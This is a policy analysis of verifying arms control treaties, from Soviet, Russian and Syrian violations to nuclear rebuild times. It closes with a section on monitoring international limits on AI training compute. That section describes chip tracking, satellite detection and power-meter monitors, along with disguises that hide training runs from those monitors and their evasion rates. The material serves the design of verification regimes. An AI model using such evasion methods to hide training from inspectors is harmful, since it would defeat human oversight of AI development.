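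The cheating went unproven for more than 14 years after the ban took effect, and Moscow did not admit it until 17 years after. If the average time to detection were 14 and a half years, the detection rate would be about 0.006 a month. With the temptation of 0.69 from the earlier examples, that rate would deter cheating only if the response window were about ten years long. The estimate is very rough because it rests on one case, but even a rate five times as high would require a two-year window. Inspectors allowed into Sverdlovsk in 1979 could probably have disproved the tainted-meat story much sooner, but they would have needed to know about Biopreparat to look for the rest of the program.

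In the case of Russia's 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, the main failure was in the response. By the American account, Russia began flight tests in the late 2000s and completed them by 2015. The United States raised the matter privately in May 2013 and publicly declared a violation of the INF Treaty in July 2014. By early 2017 Russia had deployed the missile. The United States announced in February 2019 that it would withdraw from the treaty, and did so that August. Russia denied throughout that the missile could fly 500 kilometres, and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Romania.

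The United States withdrew five years after the public finding, and Russia had a fully tested missile for about four of those years. The delay was not mainly technical, since the United States tested its own ground-launched cruise missile sixteen days after leaving the treaty. It already had similar missiles on ships and aircraft throughout this period, which made the violation less urgent and may help explain the delay.

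Mayhew and colleagues advise states to raise such concerns early and in confidence, because public disputes harden into fixed positions. The advice is sensible, but the United States had pressed the matter privately for over a year before making its accusation public, and Russia kept testing. Vladimir Putin had complained in 2007 that the treaty barred Russia from missiles that other countries near its borders were building. If Russia saw a return to the arms race as no worse than compliance, R was at least as high as C, and no detection rate would have deterred it.

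By contrast, the Soviet Union reversed an earlier violation, of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's edges, facing outwards, and relied entirely on each country's own satellites and other intelligence for verification. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. Washington later made the radar's removal a condition for any new strategic treaty. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, conceded the violation, and the Soviet Union dismantled the radar before it ever operated.

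The United States knew about both violations years before either dispute ended, so better detection doesn't explain the difference. A radar of that size takes years to build and is useless until it is finished, so pressure had time to work. Mikhail Gorbachev also wanted the treaty that Washington was withholding. By 2014 Russia had annexed Crimea, and the United States had little cooperation left to withhold.

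The Republican senator Malcolm Wallop complained in an essay on Soviet violations that the debate was full of quibbles over technical and legal trivia. He thought the real issue was the state of American military forces after two decades of arms control. Ikle made a similar point, though the Krasnoyarsk case suggests that a state can also respond to a violation by withholding something the violator wants.

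### Syria's declared and undeclared weapons

In Syria, inspectors verified the destruction of everything the government had declared, but the government still had chemical weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in autumn 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The declaration looked credible because the United States had estimated only about 1,000 tonnes. The last of the declared chemicals left the country in June 2014, and the OPCW reported in January 2016 that all of them had been destroyed.

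In April 2017, sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. International investigators held the Syrian government responsible and found that the sarin was most likely made with a chemical from Syria's original stockpile, so some of that stockpile had probably escaped destruction. Syrian forces also attacked with chlorine, which states don't have to declare because it has so many civilian uses. Those attacks violated the ban on using chemical weapons but didn't show that Syria's declaration was false.

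The size of the hidden stock remains unknown. If it was only 1 percent of the size of the declared stock, Syria would have had 13 tonnes, enough for many attacks. Inspectors began to question the declaration in 2014, when they found traces of chemicals it did not explain. By early 2025 they had opened 26 issues with the declaration and resolved seven. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said more than 100 further sites might have been involved in the programme.

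As with undeclared warheads, inspectors had little to guide them to what Syria had kept back. Verification worked for by far the larger part of the stockpile, and about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals were removed during a civil war. But even a small amount kept back would be enough for a government to terrorise a town.

By 2017 the inspectors had found the violation, but the response was again weak. The United States fired missiles at a Syrian air base that April, and struck again with Britain and France a year later. Russia, Syria's patron, vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the members of the convention suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Losing its vote in The Hague mattered little to a government fighting for survival. None of this made Assad's government give up what it had hidden. After he was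 overthrown, Syria's new rulers opened the programme to inspectors.

### Treaties about weapons that states can do without

States kept most of the limits in the inspected missile treaties, but inspections may not be why. Governments choose what to limit, and they find it easiest to accept inspections of weapons they no longer much want. The United States and Russia kept cutting after they met the START I limits, and NTI notes that their arsenals were well below those limits when the treaty expired. Fear of getting caught was probably not why they complied, since they cut more than they had promised.

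A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort a compliance rate. Suppose there are 100 possible agreements. In 50 of them, the states have little use for the weapons and would cheat 2 percent of the time, with or without inspectors. In the other 50, they badly want the weapons and would cheat 60 percent of the time without inspectors and 30 percent with them. The states sign 40 agreements of the first kind and five of the second, all with inspections.

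| | Compliance with inspectors | Compliance without inspectors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 45 signed agreements | 95% | 92% | 3 points |
| Agreements on weapons states badly want | 70% | 40% | 30 points |

The record would show 95 percent compliance, although inspectors contributed only three percentage points of it. A reader relying on that figure would expect too much compliance from a new agreement on weapons that states badly want. Inspectors would help most in such agreements, so the record can exaggerate what verification has achieved and still understate what it could add there.

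Other kinds of selection make verification look worse. If states demand inspections mainly where they distrust each other, inspected treaties will have more violations than uninspected ones even when the inspectors help. The higher scores for dangerous weapons are consistent with this. Inspected treaties may also appear to have more violations because inspectors find ones that would otherwise be missed. Before 1989, anyone counting proven violations would have had to record the Soviet Union as complying with the biological weapons ban.

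The missile treaties also covered some weapons that their owners valued. The SS-20 was a modern missile, and under the INF Treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But the political thaw that made Soviet leaders willing to admit inspectors also gave them less reason to cheat. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* reports that Moscow's violations between 1984 and 2020 closely tracked its relations with the West, falling after the Cold War and rising again as tensions returned. The report relies on American findings, and Washington may also have been quicker to accuse Moscow when relations were bad.

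*Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) examined whether tougher verification puts states off by comparing the share of each agreement's signatories that had not ratified it. That share was slightly smaller for agreements with more verification mechanisms, but the relationship was not statistically significant. This is weak evidence against the idea that strict inspections drive states away, because most agreements that states find unacceptable are dropped before anyone signs. The American proposal of 1964 for a missile freeze with extensive inspections, for instance, never became a treaty that states could refuse to ratify.

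A better comparison would follow the same treaty with and without inspectors. INF inspections ended on schedule in 2001, and Russia was testing the 9M729 within about a decade. Inspectors might well have missed a new missile at a test range even if inspections had continued, because they could visit only listed sites. New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia formally suspended them, citing travel restrictions, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Apart from the possible small excess in 2024, Russia kept observing the warhead ceilings even after it suspended the whole treaty, according to CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence research centre.

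Russia's restraint without inspectors suggests that it saw little to gain from exceeding the ceilings by much. But both countries could still monitor each other by satellite, and each could have answered a large build-up by loading stored warheads onto its own missiles. The threat of that response may have deterred cheating more than inspections did, and it depended on how fast each side could rearm.

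## How fast weapons can be rebuilt, and why it matters most near zero

How fast a state can rearm depends on what it kept and what it is trying to build. Its goal may be enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb, one finished bomb, or a force that would worry a nuclear rival. These goals can take very different lengths of time to reach, and estimates that seem to conflict often measure different things.

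### Material, one bomb and a usable force

A state that has only stored its warheads can return them to its missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists expected some American and Russian increases to take weeks or months and others years. Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein (2025), in *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*, consider reloading fairly easy technically, but add that large-scale reloading would take time and could be visible to satellites.

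Building new bombs takes longer. In a 1996 version of his study, Fetter estimated how quickly an industrialised country could do this in a national emergency, after openly leaving a disarmament agreement. He counted about thirty countries with the necessary industry and scientists. The last two columns of the table show the longer of two estimates, one for producing the material and one for designing and making the bomb, because he expected a country to do most of the work on the bomb while it was still producing the material.

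| What the country starts with | Time to material for a few bombs | First bomb, former nuclear power | First bomb, other industrialised country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | None | As little as 1 month | Up to 12 months |
| A working enrichment or reprocessing plant | 1–2 months | 1–2 months | Up to 12 months |
| A reactor, but no such plant | 6–12 months | 6–12 months | 6–12 months |
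| No nuclear facilities | 12–24 months | 12–24 months | 12–24 months |

Fetter allowed a country that starts with nothing and chooses plutonium 6 to 18 months to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. The fuel would then need one to three months in the reactor, about three months to cool and one to three months of reprocessing. The total is 11 to 27 months. Shaping the metal into warhead cores, called pits, would take another week or two.

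Public arguments about Iran's "breakout time" usually concern only the first of these quantities, the time needed to get enough material for one bomb. When Iran signed the 2015 nuclear deal, it had enrichment plants but no bomb. A country in that position might have the material in a month or two but need a year to have a bomb. Being close to a bomb is also different from deciding to build one. Mayhew and colleagues pointed out in May 2025 that Iran had been technically able to pursue nuclear weapons for many years and had not chosen to.

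South Africa is the only country known to have built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It made six bombs in the 1980s and began to dismantle them in July 1990. Within a year it had destroyed the documents, closed the production and assembly plants, and cast the uranium into standard shapes for storage. Fetter estimates that, in general, a former nuclear power with such uranium could build a bomb in as little as a month. South Africa would probably have needed longer without its documents and plants, but it still had the material and people who had done the work before.

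How long a state would need to build a usable force is harder to estimate. Mayhew and colleagues count a state as rearmed once it has produced ten or more weapons. They think a working plant could make 10 to 100 plutonium cores within months only if the state ignored most safety standards, and would otherwise need years. Turning the cores into weapons might take as long again. They estimate that building a few dozen weapons would take five to ten years longer if the state had destroyed all its enrichment and reprocessing plants, including civilian ones.

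That estimate is compatible with Fetter's one to two years for a country without nuclear facilities, although it seems much slower. For example, if a country had material for three bombs after 18 months, and its small plant then produced enough for five more each year, it would reach 30 weapons about seven years after it started.

All these figures are expert judgements, since no state has dismantled an arsenal and then rebuilt it. The closest evidence comes from states building their first weapons. The United States started the Manhattan Project with no nuclear industry and, according to Fetter, built two kinds of bomb in less than three years. He concluded from the experience of Iraq and North Korea that a developing country with little nuclear infrastructure would need five years or more.

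### Why the last reductions are the hardest

Inspectors can compare a state's plutonium declaration with what its reactors should have produced. Fetter thought they could estimate past production to within perhaps 5 percent, provided the records were complete and accurate. The United States had about 100 tonnes of military plutonium in the mid-1990s, so a 5 percent error would be about 5 tonnes, enough for 1,250 warheads at the 4 kilograms per warhead Fetter assumed. The same calculation gives 1,500 warheads for Russia and about 30 for Britain.

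This error does not shrink when a state dismantles its weapons, because it concerns material that reactors produced decades ago. It can also arise without bad faith. Early weapons programmes kept poor records of some materials. Soviet plant managers, who had to meet annual quotas, may have understated their output in good years and stored the surplus for bad ones.

Inspectors can check the records by measuring the mix of isotopes in a reactor's permanent parts, such as its graphite, which shows how much energy the reactor produced over its lifetime and therefore roughly how much plutonium. Fetter put the uncertainty of this method at about 10 percent. If its errors were independent of those in the records, combining the two estimates would reduce the uncertainty only from 5 percent for the records alone to 4.5 percent. The method is more useful for exposing forged records than for making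 honest ones more precise.

Even South Africa's small programme was hard to audit. The government said its enrichment plant had produced much less weapons uranium than it was designed to, because there had been accidents and the plant also made reactor fuel. The IAEA accepted this mainly because the original handwritten operating records matched the declaration to within 25 kilograms. When inspectors compared the uranium entering the plant with the uranium leaving it, the uncertainty was much larger. They could have reduced it by testing the leftover uranium in some 600 cylinders, but the agency decided the extra confidence was not worth the cost.

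South Africa was also a favourable case because it faced no nuclear-armed enemy and had little reason to cheat. The largest nuclear powers have stockpiles about a thousand times the size of South Africa's, and each fears what the others might keep.

The next table shows how a fixed accounting error and a fixed violation matter more as arsenals shrink. The error is the 1,250 warheads' worth of American plutonium, and the violation is a dozen hidden warheads. The payoffs from a breakout with those warheads are invented, and the payoffs for compliance and a renewed race are the usual 3 and 1.

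| Warheads each side may keep | Accounting error, as a multiple of the arsenal | Hidden warheads, as a share of the arsenal | Payoff from breakout | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,550 | 0.8 | 0.8% | 3.1 | 5% |
| 200 | 6 | 6% | 3.5 | 20% |
| 20 | 63 | 60% | 5 | 50% |
| 0 | – | – | 9 | 75% |

In 1960, the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn warned against disarming too far. He thought that states could correct a violation only if its military effect was small compared with the existing balance, as Ford (2010) recounts in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*.

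The relevant rebuild time also shortens near zero, because a smaller violation is enough to matter. While both sides have hundreds of warheads, a cheater has to build a sizeable force, which could take years. But a single bomb may be enough once neither side has any, and a former nuclear power with stored plutonium could build one in about a month. At the time of Fetter's study, the IAEA's goal was to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within a month, so inspectors who met that goal might still discover the diversion only as the bomb was finished.

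Some checks become easier at zero. Inspectors no longer have to count warheads, since any warhead they find is a violation. Inspectors from non-nuclear countries can take a larger part once states have destroyed their plutonium cores, whose shapes and weights are usually secret. Inspectors can also measure the declared material more precisely after the host has converted it to a form that reveals no secrets. But these improvements mostly help inspectors check what a state has declared, and do little to help them find what it has kept back.

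### How confident inspectors could be

Fetter thought inspectors could be certain that a state had eliminated its missile silos and missile submarines. Doubts about hidden missiles would fade over time, because missiles lose their military value unless crews test them, maintain them and train with them. Hidden bombs would be a much bigger problem. He judged that a state could conceal a few dozen, and perhaps a few hundred, without much technical difficulty. It could forge records to show it had never assembled them, or claim to have lost them in a submarine accident or used them in tests.

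A small team could look after a hidden stock just by examining the bombs from time to time. Depending on the design, some parts might need replacing every 20 or 30 years. Some bombs also need fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion, but the state could wait until it wanted to use the bombs and then take the tritium from civilian supplies.

Fetter thought inspectors would be unlikely to find such a stock unless someone who knew about it talked. A state can limit that knowledge to a handful of people, whereas a programme to build new bombs would involve several hundred scientists and technicians. If, for illustration, each person who knew had an independent 1 percent chance of exposing the secret each year, the annual chance of a leak would be about 5 percent with five people and 95 percent with 300. Fetter expected leaks to be more likely in open democracies and warned against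 relying on them in countries whose governments punish even minor dissent.

New production also leaves physical traces. Making enough material for five weapons a year requires 25 to 50 tonnes of uranium concentrate, at least 1 percent of most countries' output. Instruments thousands of kilometres downwind can detect gases from existing reprocessing plants. Enrichment plants give off much less, and a small plant of either kind would be harder to find if it were designed for secrecy.

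Because a hidden stock leaves so few traces, years of finding nothing are only weak evidence that nothing is there. Suppose a government believes there is a 10 percent chance that its rival has hidden a dozen bombs, and that inspectors would have a 1 percent chance each year of finding them. After ten years without a discovery, the government should still put the chance at 9 percent. If inspectors had a 20 percent chance each year, the government could lower its estimate to about 1 percent.

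The right to inspect any site at short notice helps only if inspectors know where to go. Fetter warned that a cheater might plant false clues to lead them away from the real site, then point to the fruitless searches as proof of its innocence.

Fetter concluded that determined inspection could rule out large-scale cheating but not a dozen or even a hundred "bombs in the basement". States would therefore have to regard such cheating as very unlikely or unimportant before they disarmed completely. That takes trust, which he thought would develop together with verification. Carrying out the INF Treaty, for example, helped create the conditions for START I, which would not have been signed or ratified without extensive verification.

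### Could the ability to rebuild deter cheating?

If inspectors cannot rule out a few hidden bombs, disarmed states need some other protection against them. Schell and Mazarr proposed letting states keep the means to rebuild their weapons. The idea goes back to 1946, when the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, proposed distributing internationally run nuclear plants among the major powers. If one country seized the plants on its territory, others could seize theirs.

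Schell revived the idea in *The Abolition* in 1984, arguing that abolishing nuclear weapons would not end deterrence because "factory would deter factory". In the 1990s Mazarr described "virtual" arsenals of a few dozen disassembled weapons. Fetter discussed a version in which states would store cores and other components separately under international monitoring. Removing the components would alert other countries, which would then assemble their own weapons. States would also have less reason to hide bombs as insurance against other states' hidden bombs.

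Thomas Schelling was unconvinced. In a 2009 article that Ford discusses, he asked what would happen if a major war broke out, or seemed about to, between countries that had given up nuclear weapons. Each would have to assume the other was rebuilding, and each would have plans to attack the other's nuclear facilities. Schelling predicted that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt".

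Both sides can accept that rebuilding would be quick, but they disagree about how long a lead must last to be useful. Suppose two states each need 30 days to build their first weapons, and the victim takes ten days to notice the cheater's work and decide to respond. The cheater then has a monopoly for ten days. Schell's argument holds only if that is too short to exploit, while Schelling's warning applies only if it is long enough for a threat or an attack.

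Since equal rebuild times cancel out, the lead would still be ten days if rebuilding took two years. But governments would then have about two years, instead of a month, to stop the race. That makes slow rebuilding safer in a crisis, even when it doesn't shorten the cheater's lead.

The proposal also works best if states can rebuild at roughly the same speed. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of nuclear deterrence, expected states to worry constantly about falling behind and to compete to shorten their rebuild times. A slower state would have the most to fear from a crisis and the strongest motive to hide a few finished bombs. Ford adds that more countries are acquiring the technology, so each state might have to prepare for several rivals at once, or for a coalition.

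Political hesitation could also lengthen the cheater's lead by delaying the response, even if factories can rebuild weapons quickly. Peter Wilson, a defence analyst whom Ford cites, doubted that an American president would readily restart weapons production if doing so might prompt many other countries to build weapons. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, feared that governments would avoid recognising a violation because the consequences would be so serious.

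Everyone in the debate agrees that the rebuilding facilities would have to survive an attack. Schell himself insisted on it. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz thought that states could make a successful attack much less likely by burying the facilities deep underground and dispersing them. Ford replied that a state would have to protect a whole chain, including stores of material, production and assembly plants, missiles and communications. An attacker could stop the rebuilding by destroying any one link.

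In an invented example, a state has five missile submarines, each with a 50 percent chance of surviving an attack, so the chance that at least one survives is 97 percent. If rebuilding requires all five of the state's facilities, and each has a 90 percent chance of surviving, the chance that it can rebuild is only 59 percent. A spare copy of each facility would raise that to 95 percent, but would double the number of sites inspectors had to watch and give a cheater more legal activity in which to hide violations.

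Inspection also makes the facilities more vulnerable. In *Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament*, a VERTIC report, Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2011) point out that verifying these sites would almost unavoidably reveal their location and purpose. The conflict Coe and Vaynman describe between reassurance and security would therefore be especially sharp here, because the inspected facilities would be the state's main protection against a cheater.

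Mazarr answered the worry about a race by arguing that states were very unlikely to plan to launch weapons as soon as they reassembled them. Ford found little basis for that confidence, since the state that finished first could have a powerful reason to strike, whatever its official plans. Bruce Blair argued that once states had made some weapons ready, those weapons would steady the later stages of a crisis. Ford noted that this comes close to admitting that existing weapons are more stable than potential ones.

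No two disarmed states have raced to rebuild their weapons, so both sides of the debate rely on reasoning and analogy. Critics point to 1914, when the European powers hurried to mobilise for fear of being caught unprepared. The rocket experiment at Monash University gives the critics a little support, because many players struck as soon as they could see they were ahead, but the stakes were only a few dollars.

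The threat of a renewed arms race is also a poor deterrent against some states. A country that wants nuclear weapons to hold off a much stronger conventional army may prefer a world in which everyone has them to one in which nobody does.

Ford left open whether the approach could work at zero, but he thought it had already helped the United States make cuts short of zero. In the 1990s Washington reduced its deployed warheads while keeping others in reserve. In its 2010 nuclear policy review, it planned to replace some of that reserve with the capacity to produce new warheads. This use of the approach is less demanding because existing weapons still deter an attack while factories build new ones.

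### Making disarmament harder to reverse

A different approach is to make rebuilding as slow as possible. Cliff and colleagues argue that nuclear disarmament can never be strictly irreversible, since the knowledge survives and a determined state can rebuild the rest. They therefore treat irreversibility as a matter of degree, based on how costly and difficult rearmament would be. The table lists nine measures that Mayhew and colleagues assessed, with their estimates of how each would affect rebuild time.

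| Measure | Effect on rebuild time |
|---|---|
| Remove warheads from missiles and disable the missiles | Small, though others might see the reversal |
| Monitor stored warheads and cores | Small, though inspectors would notice their removal |
| Destroy the cores | Months to a year if the plant that makes them still works, and years for a larger force |
| Stop producing cores | Adds months or years |
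| Destroy or disable the plants that make cores | Extends it to several years |
| Convert weapons material into forms that bombs cannot use | Adds at least two to five years |
| Close military enrichment and reprocessing plants and plutonium reactors | Adds about five years, or less if the state has a large civilian nuclear industry |
| Stop funding weapon design laboratories | Makes rebuilding slower and more expensive, with no estimate in years |
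| Destroy civilian enrichment and reprocessing plants as well | Adds five to ten years, perhaps more, for a few dozen weapons |

These times cannot be added together, because a state could rebuild several plants at once. They also depend on technology. Mayhew and colleagues warn that 3D printing could make it easier to produce cores cheaply and without attracting attention.

Plutonium is harder to dispose of than highly enriched uranium. A state can mix highly enriched uranium with natural uranium and use it as reactor fuel, and would then have to enrich the mixture again to make a bomb. Dilution does not work for plutonium, because bombs can use almost any mixture of its isotopes and chemists can separate it from other elements. The main options are to use it in reactor fuel or combine it with highly radioactive waste. Both make it about as hard to recover as the plutonium in ordinary spent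 fuel. A US National Academy of Sciences study estimated that even the fastest options would take at least a decade.

A state could change its mind during that decade. Cliff and colleagues imagine a state giving up its last weapon and a new government deciding a year later to rebuild. If the state began disposing of material and closing plants only when it gave up that last weapon, most of the material and plants would remain. They recommend starting while states are still reducing their arsenals, so that little is left when the last warhead is dismantled. Temporary measures may delay rebuilding for less time. When North Korea agreed to disable facilities at its Yongbyon nuclear site, the work was meant to delay a restart by only about a year.

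The measures that would slow rebuilding the most are also the most politically difficult. If disarmament meant closing every enrichment and reprocessing plant, countries that depend on nuclear power would have to pay for other sources of electricity. In a survey by Mayhew and colleagues, officials from non-nuclear states were evenly split on whether to restrict civilian fuel production and processing.

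Equal obligations can leave states with unequal rebuild times. Suppose two states have eliminated all their weapons material and military plants, but A still has power reactors and B has none. On figures within Fetter's ranges, A might need nine months to build a bomb and B 18. If each state also needs a month to decide on a response, A would take 10 months to respond to cheating and B 19. Suppose a cheater needs a six-month lead. Inspectors would then have 18 + 6 − 10 = 14 months to catch B in time for A to respond. The window for catching A is 9 + 6 − 19 = −4 months, so B would rebuild four months too late even if inspectors caught A immediately.

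Slow rebuilding is most dangerous when another state has secretly kept finished bombs. Suppose A reveals a hidden stock during a crisis, and B takes a month to decide how to respond. If B still has cores in monitored storage and can assemble them into weapons in another month, A's monopoly lasts two months. If B has destroyed its material and all its nuclear facilities, Fetter's estimates imply it will need one to two years to build even a few bombs, and much longer to build a force. Destroying material and facilities gives inspectors more time to find a new programme, but it also increases what a state can gain by hiding old weapons, which are the hardest to find.

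This may make governments unwilling to take the last steps. Cliff and colleagues note that nuclear powers may be more reluctant to disarm if they can never reverse the decision. The end of nuclear testing suggests a compromise. Nick Ritchie, whose study Mayhew and colleagues cite, argues that governments accepted it partly because they could still see a way to resume. The longer they go without testing, the more of the necessary skills they would have to reinvent.

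States could gradually give up their ability to rebuild in a similar way. They might keep a limited number of cores in monitored storage while inspectors checked each other's records, then destroy the cores as doubts about hidden stocks eased. Fetter thought this could be a "useful way station" if states agreed on rules to prevent a rush to rearm in a crisis. Something would eventually have to replace the stored cores as a hedge, and Fetter's other safeguards, such as pledges to aid a victim or an international force, could do so. But he noted that states would need a high degree of trust to set them up.

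## Verifying limits on AI compute and capabilities, and how fast a paused programme can restart

A state that has paused an AI programme may still have its chips, its engineers and copies of its models, and could resume training within days, whereas a state that has destroyed its warheads may need years to build a new arsenal. Inspectors therefore have much less time to detect a violation of limits on AI than of limits on missiles, unless the agreement also makes restarting slower.

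### What an agreement could limit

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for any above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so the ban would cover runs of a size that companies have already completed.

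The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100s (a common Nvidia AI chip), or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft would also prohibit research aimed at more capable general models, but companies could keep running their existing models.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals. Two of them would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP, a limit a thousand times higher. Daley considers a milder agreement, under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, without capping them.

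| Limit on | How easily others can detect a breach | How fast a state could break out |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large clusters are visible and few factories make the chips, but small clusters are easy to hide | Months or years, if the state has to replace chips and data centres |
| Training runs | Fairly easily in a known data centre, but not in an unknown one | Hours to years, depending on the number of chips and the size of the run |
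| Capabilities | Only through tests whose results both sides may dispute | At once, if the state has already trained the model |
| Deployments | With difficulty, because a forbidden model can look like a permitted one from outside | As long as it takes to copy the model and start it |

Two inspectors who count the chips in a room should get the same number, but two who test a model may get different results, because what it can do depends on its instructions, its tools and the time it has to work on a problem. A test can prove that a model has an ability, but not that it lacks one. Fujimoto and Benz note that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no equivalent. Methods for examining a model's inner workings have not yet produced evidence that all experts would accept.

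Chips are only a proxy for the capabilities governments worry about. Daley points out that letting a finished model reason for longer can give it new abilities without further training, so a state could respect every limit on training and still make its AI more capable. AI chips are also hard to police, even though they are easy to recognise, because the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden work.

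### Seven ways to monitor

Each of the methods that researchers have proposed misses something, so most proposals combine several.

| Method | What it can catch | What escapes it | Readiness | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip tracking | Missing chips and diverted shipments | Undeclared chips sold before tracking began | Feasible for new chips, harder for old ones | How much computing power a state has |
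| Satellites and electricity records | Undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts | Smaller or disguised sites | Satellites are in use; records need the help of utilities | Little beyond location and size |
| Data-centre inspections | Undeclared chips and equipment at known sites | Work between visits, and unknown sites | Usable now | Bottlenecks, layout and military users |
| Power meters on site | Training during declared idle time or other work | Well-disguised training | Tests on one chip and in simulations | The timing of experiments and outages |
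| Records of network traffic | Undeclared data entering or leaving | Work that stays inside the building | A design on paper | Patterns of use |
| Controls built into chips | Forbidden work as it runs | Older chips, and chips whose owners tamper with them | Early development | Depends on the design |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that employ many people | Small loyal teams and automated research | Usable now, with legal precedents | Whatever else those people know |

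### Finding the chips

New chips are the easiest to track because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the special memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If tracking failed, the parties could halt production at a handful of sites.

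Chips already sold are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, but that about a million might stay unaccounted for. Epoch had traced only 15 percent of the chips to specific facilities, though it looked only for large ones.

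Satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling towers look out of place on such small buildings. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. The 10,000-chip boundary rests on that single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites, but a state that deliberately hides its chips may be able to conceal larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, although they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal.

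The danger from a hidden site depends on the training run it has to complete. The next table assumes that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a little under half its maximum.

| H100s in the hidden site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 9.5 months |

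A site too small for satellites to identify could exceed MIRI's limit within a month, so enforcing that limit depends on tracking chips and searching for old ones. With a limit of 10^27 FLOP, only a very large hidden site is an immediate threat, and it would have to stay hidden for most of a year to exceed the limit.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is optimistic about detecting secret projects. His group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a slowdown and temporary pause by the United States and China in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he argued that about 99 percent of the relevant compute sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. One percent of 20.2 million is about 200,000 chips. If each matched an H100 and someone gathered them all,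 they could complete a 10^27 run in about five months. During a pause, however, the open projects would not advance, so even a slow secret project would eventually overtake them.

### Watching what known chips do

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as ready to use and the most straightforward method, but inspections take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The MIRI draft would close those gaps by giving inspectors continuous physical access at first.

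Power meters could also help inspectors check what a chip is being used for. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip sat idle or ran a small language model. Software learned the pattern of this permitted work and flagged anything different. It needed no examples of AI training, so inspectors would not have to guess how an operator might disguise it. In a day of testing, the software caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

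One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. But if every chip produced one every 8.8 hours, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 an hour, and inspectors would need stronger evidence before accusing anyone. The monitor can also fail if training gets into the recordings of permitted work that set its alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used for this, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training entirely and gave no sign that anything was wrong. He tested only one chip, and he did not test operators who adjusted their disguises to the monitor.

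A power meter for a whole building would be easier to install and protect. In a large training run, thousands of chips alternate in step between calculating and exchanging results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that tracks this rhythm as it drifts. In simulated five-minute observations, the software detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

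They then tried eight disguises. The best one, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, the software still caught at least 87 percent of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If a run that escaped one day had the same chance of being caught the next, the detection rate would be about 60 a month. With the usual temptation of 0.69, that rate would deter cheating even with a response window of only eight hours. Monitoring 100 data centres would produce about 37 false alarms a year.

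Disguising a training run also takes more compute. In small training experiments, the best disguise needed 93 to 267 percent more to reach the same result, which would stretch a 9.5-month run to between 18 and 35 months. But all the power data were simulated with a mathematical model, and the software detects a rhythm that other kinds of work can also produce. If the figures hold up in practice, a cheater would have little chance of hiding a run in a metered data centre and would look for chips that inspectors did not know about.

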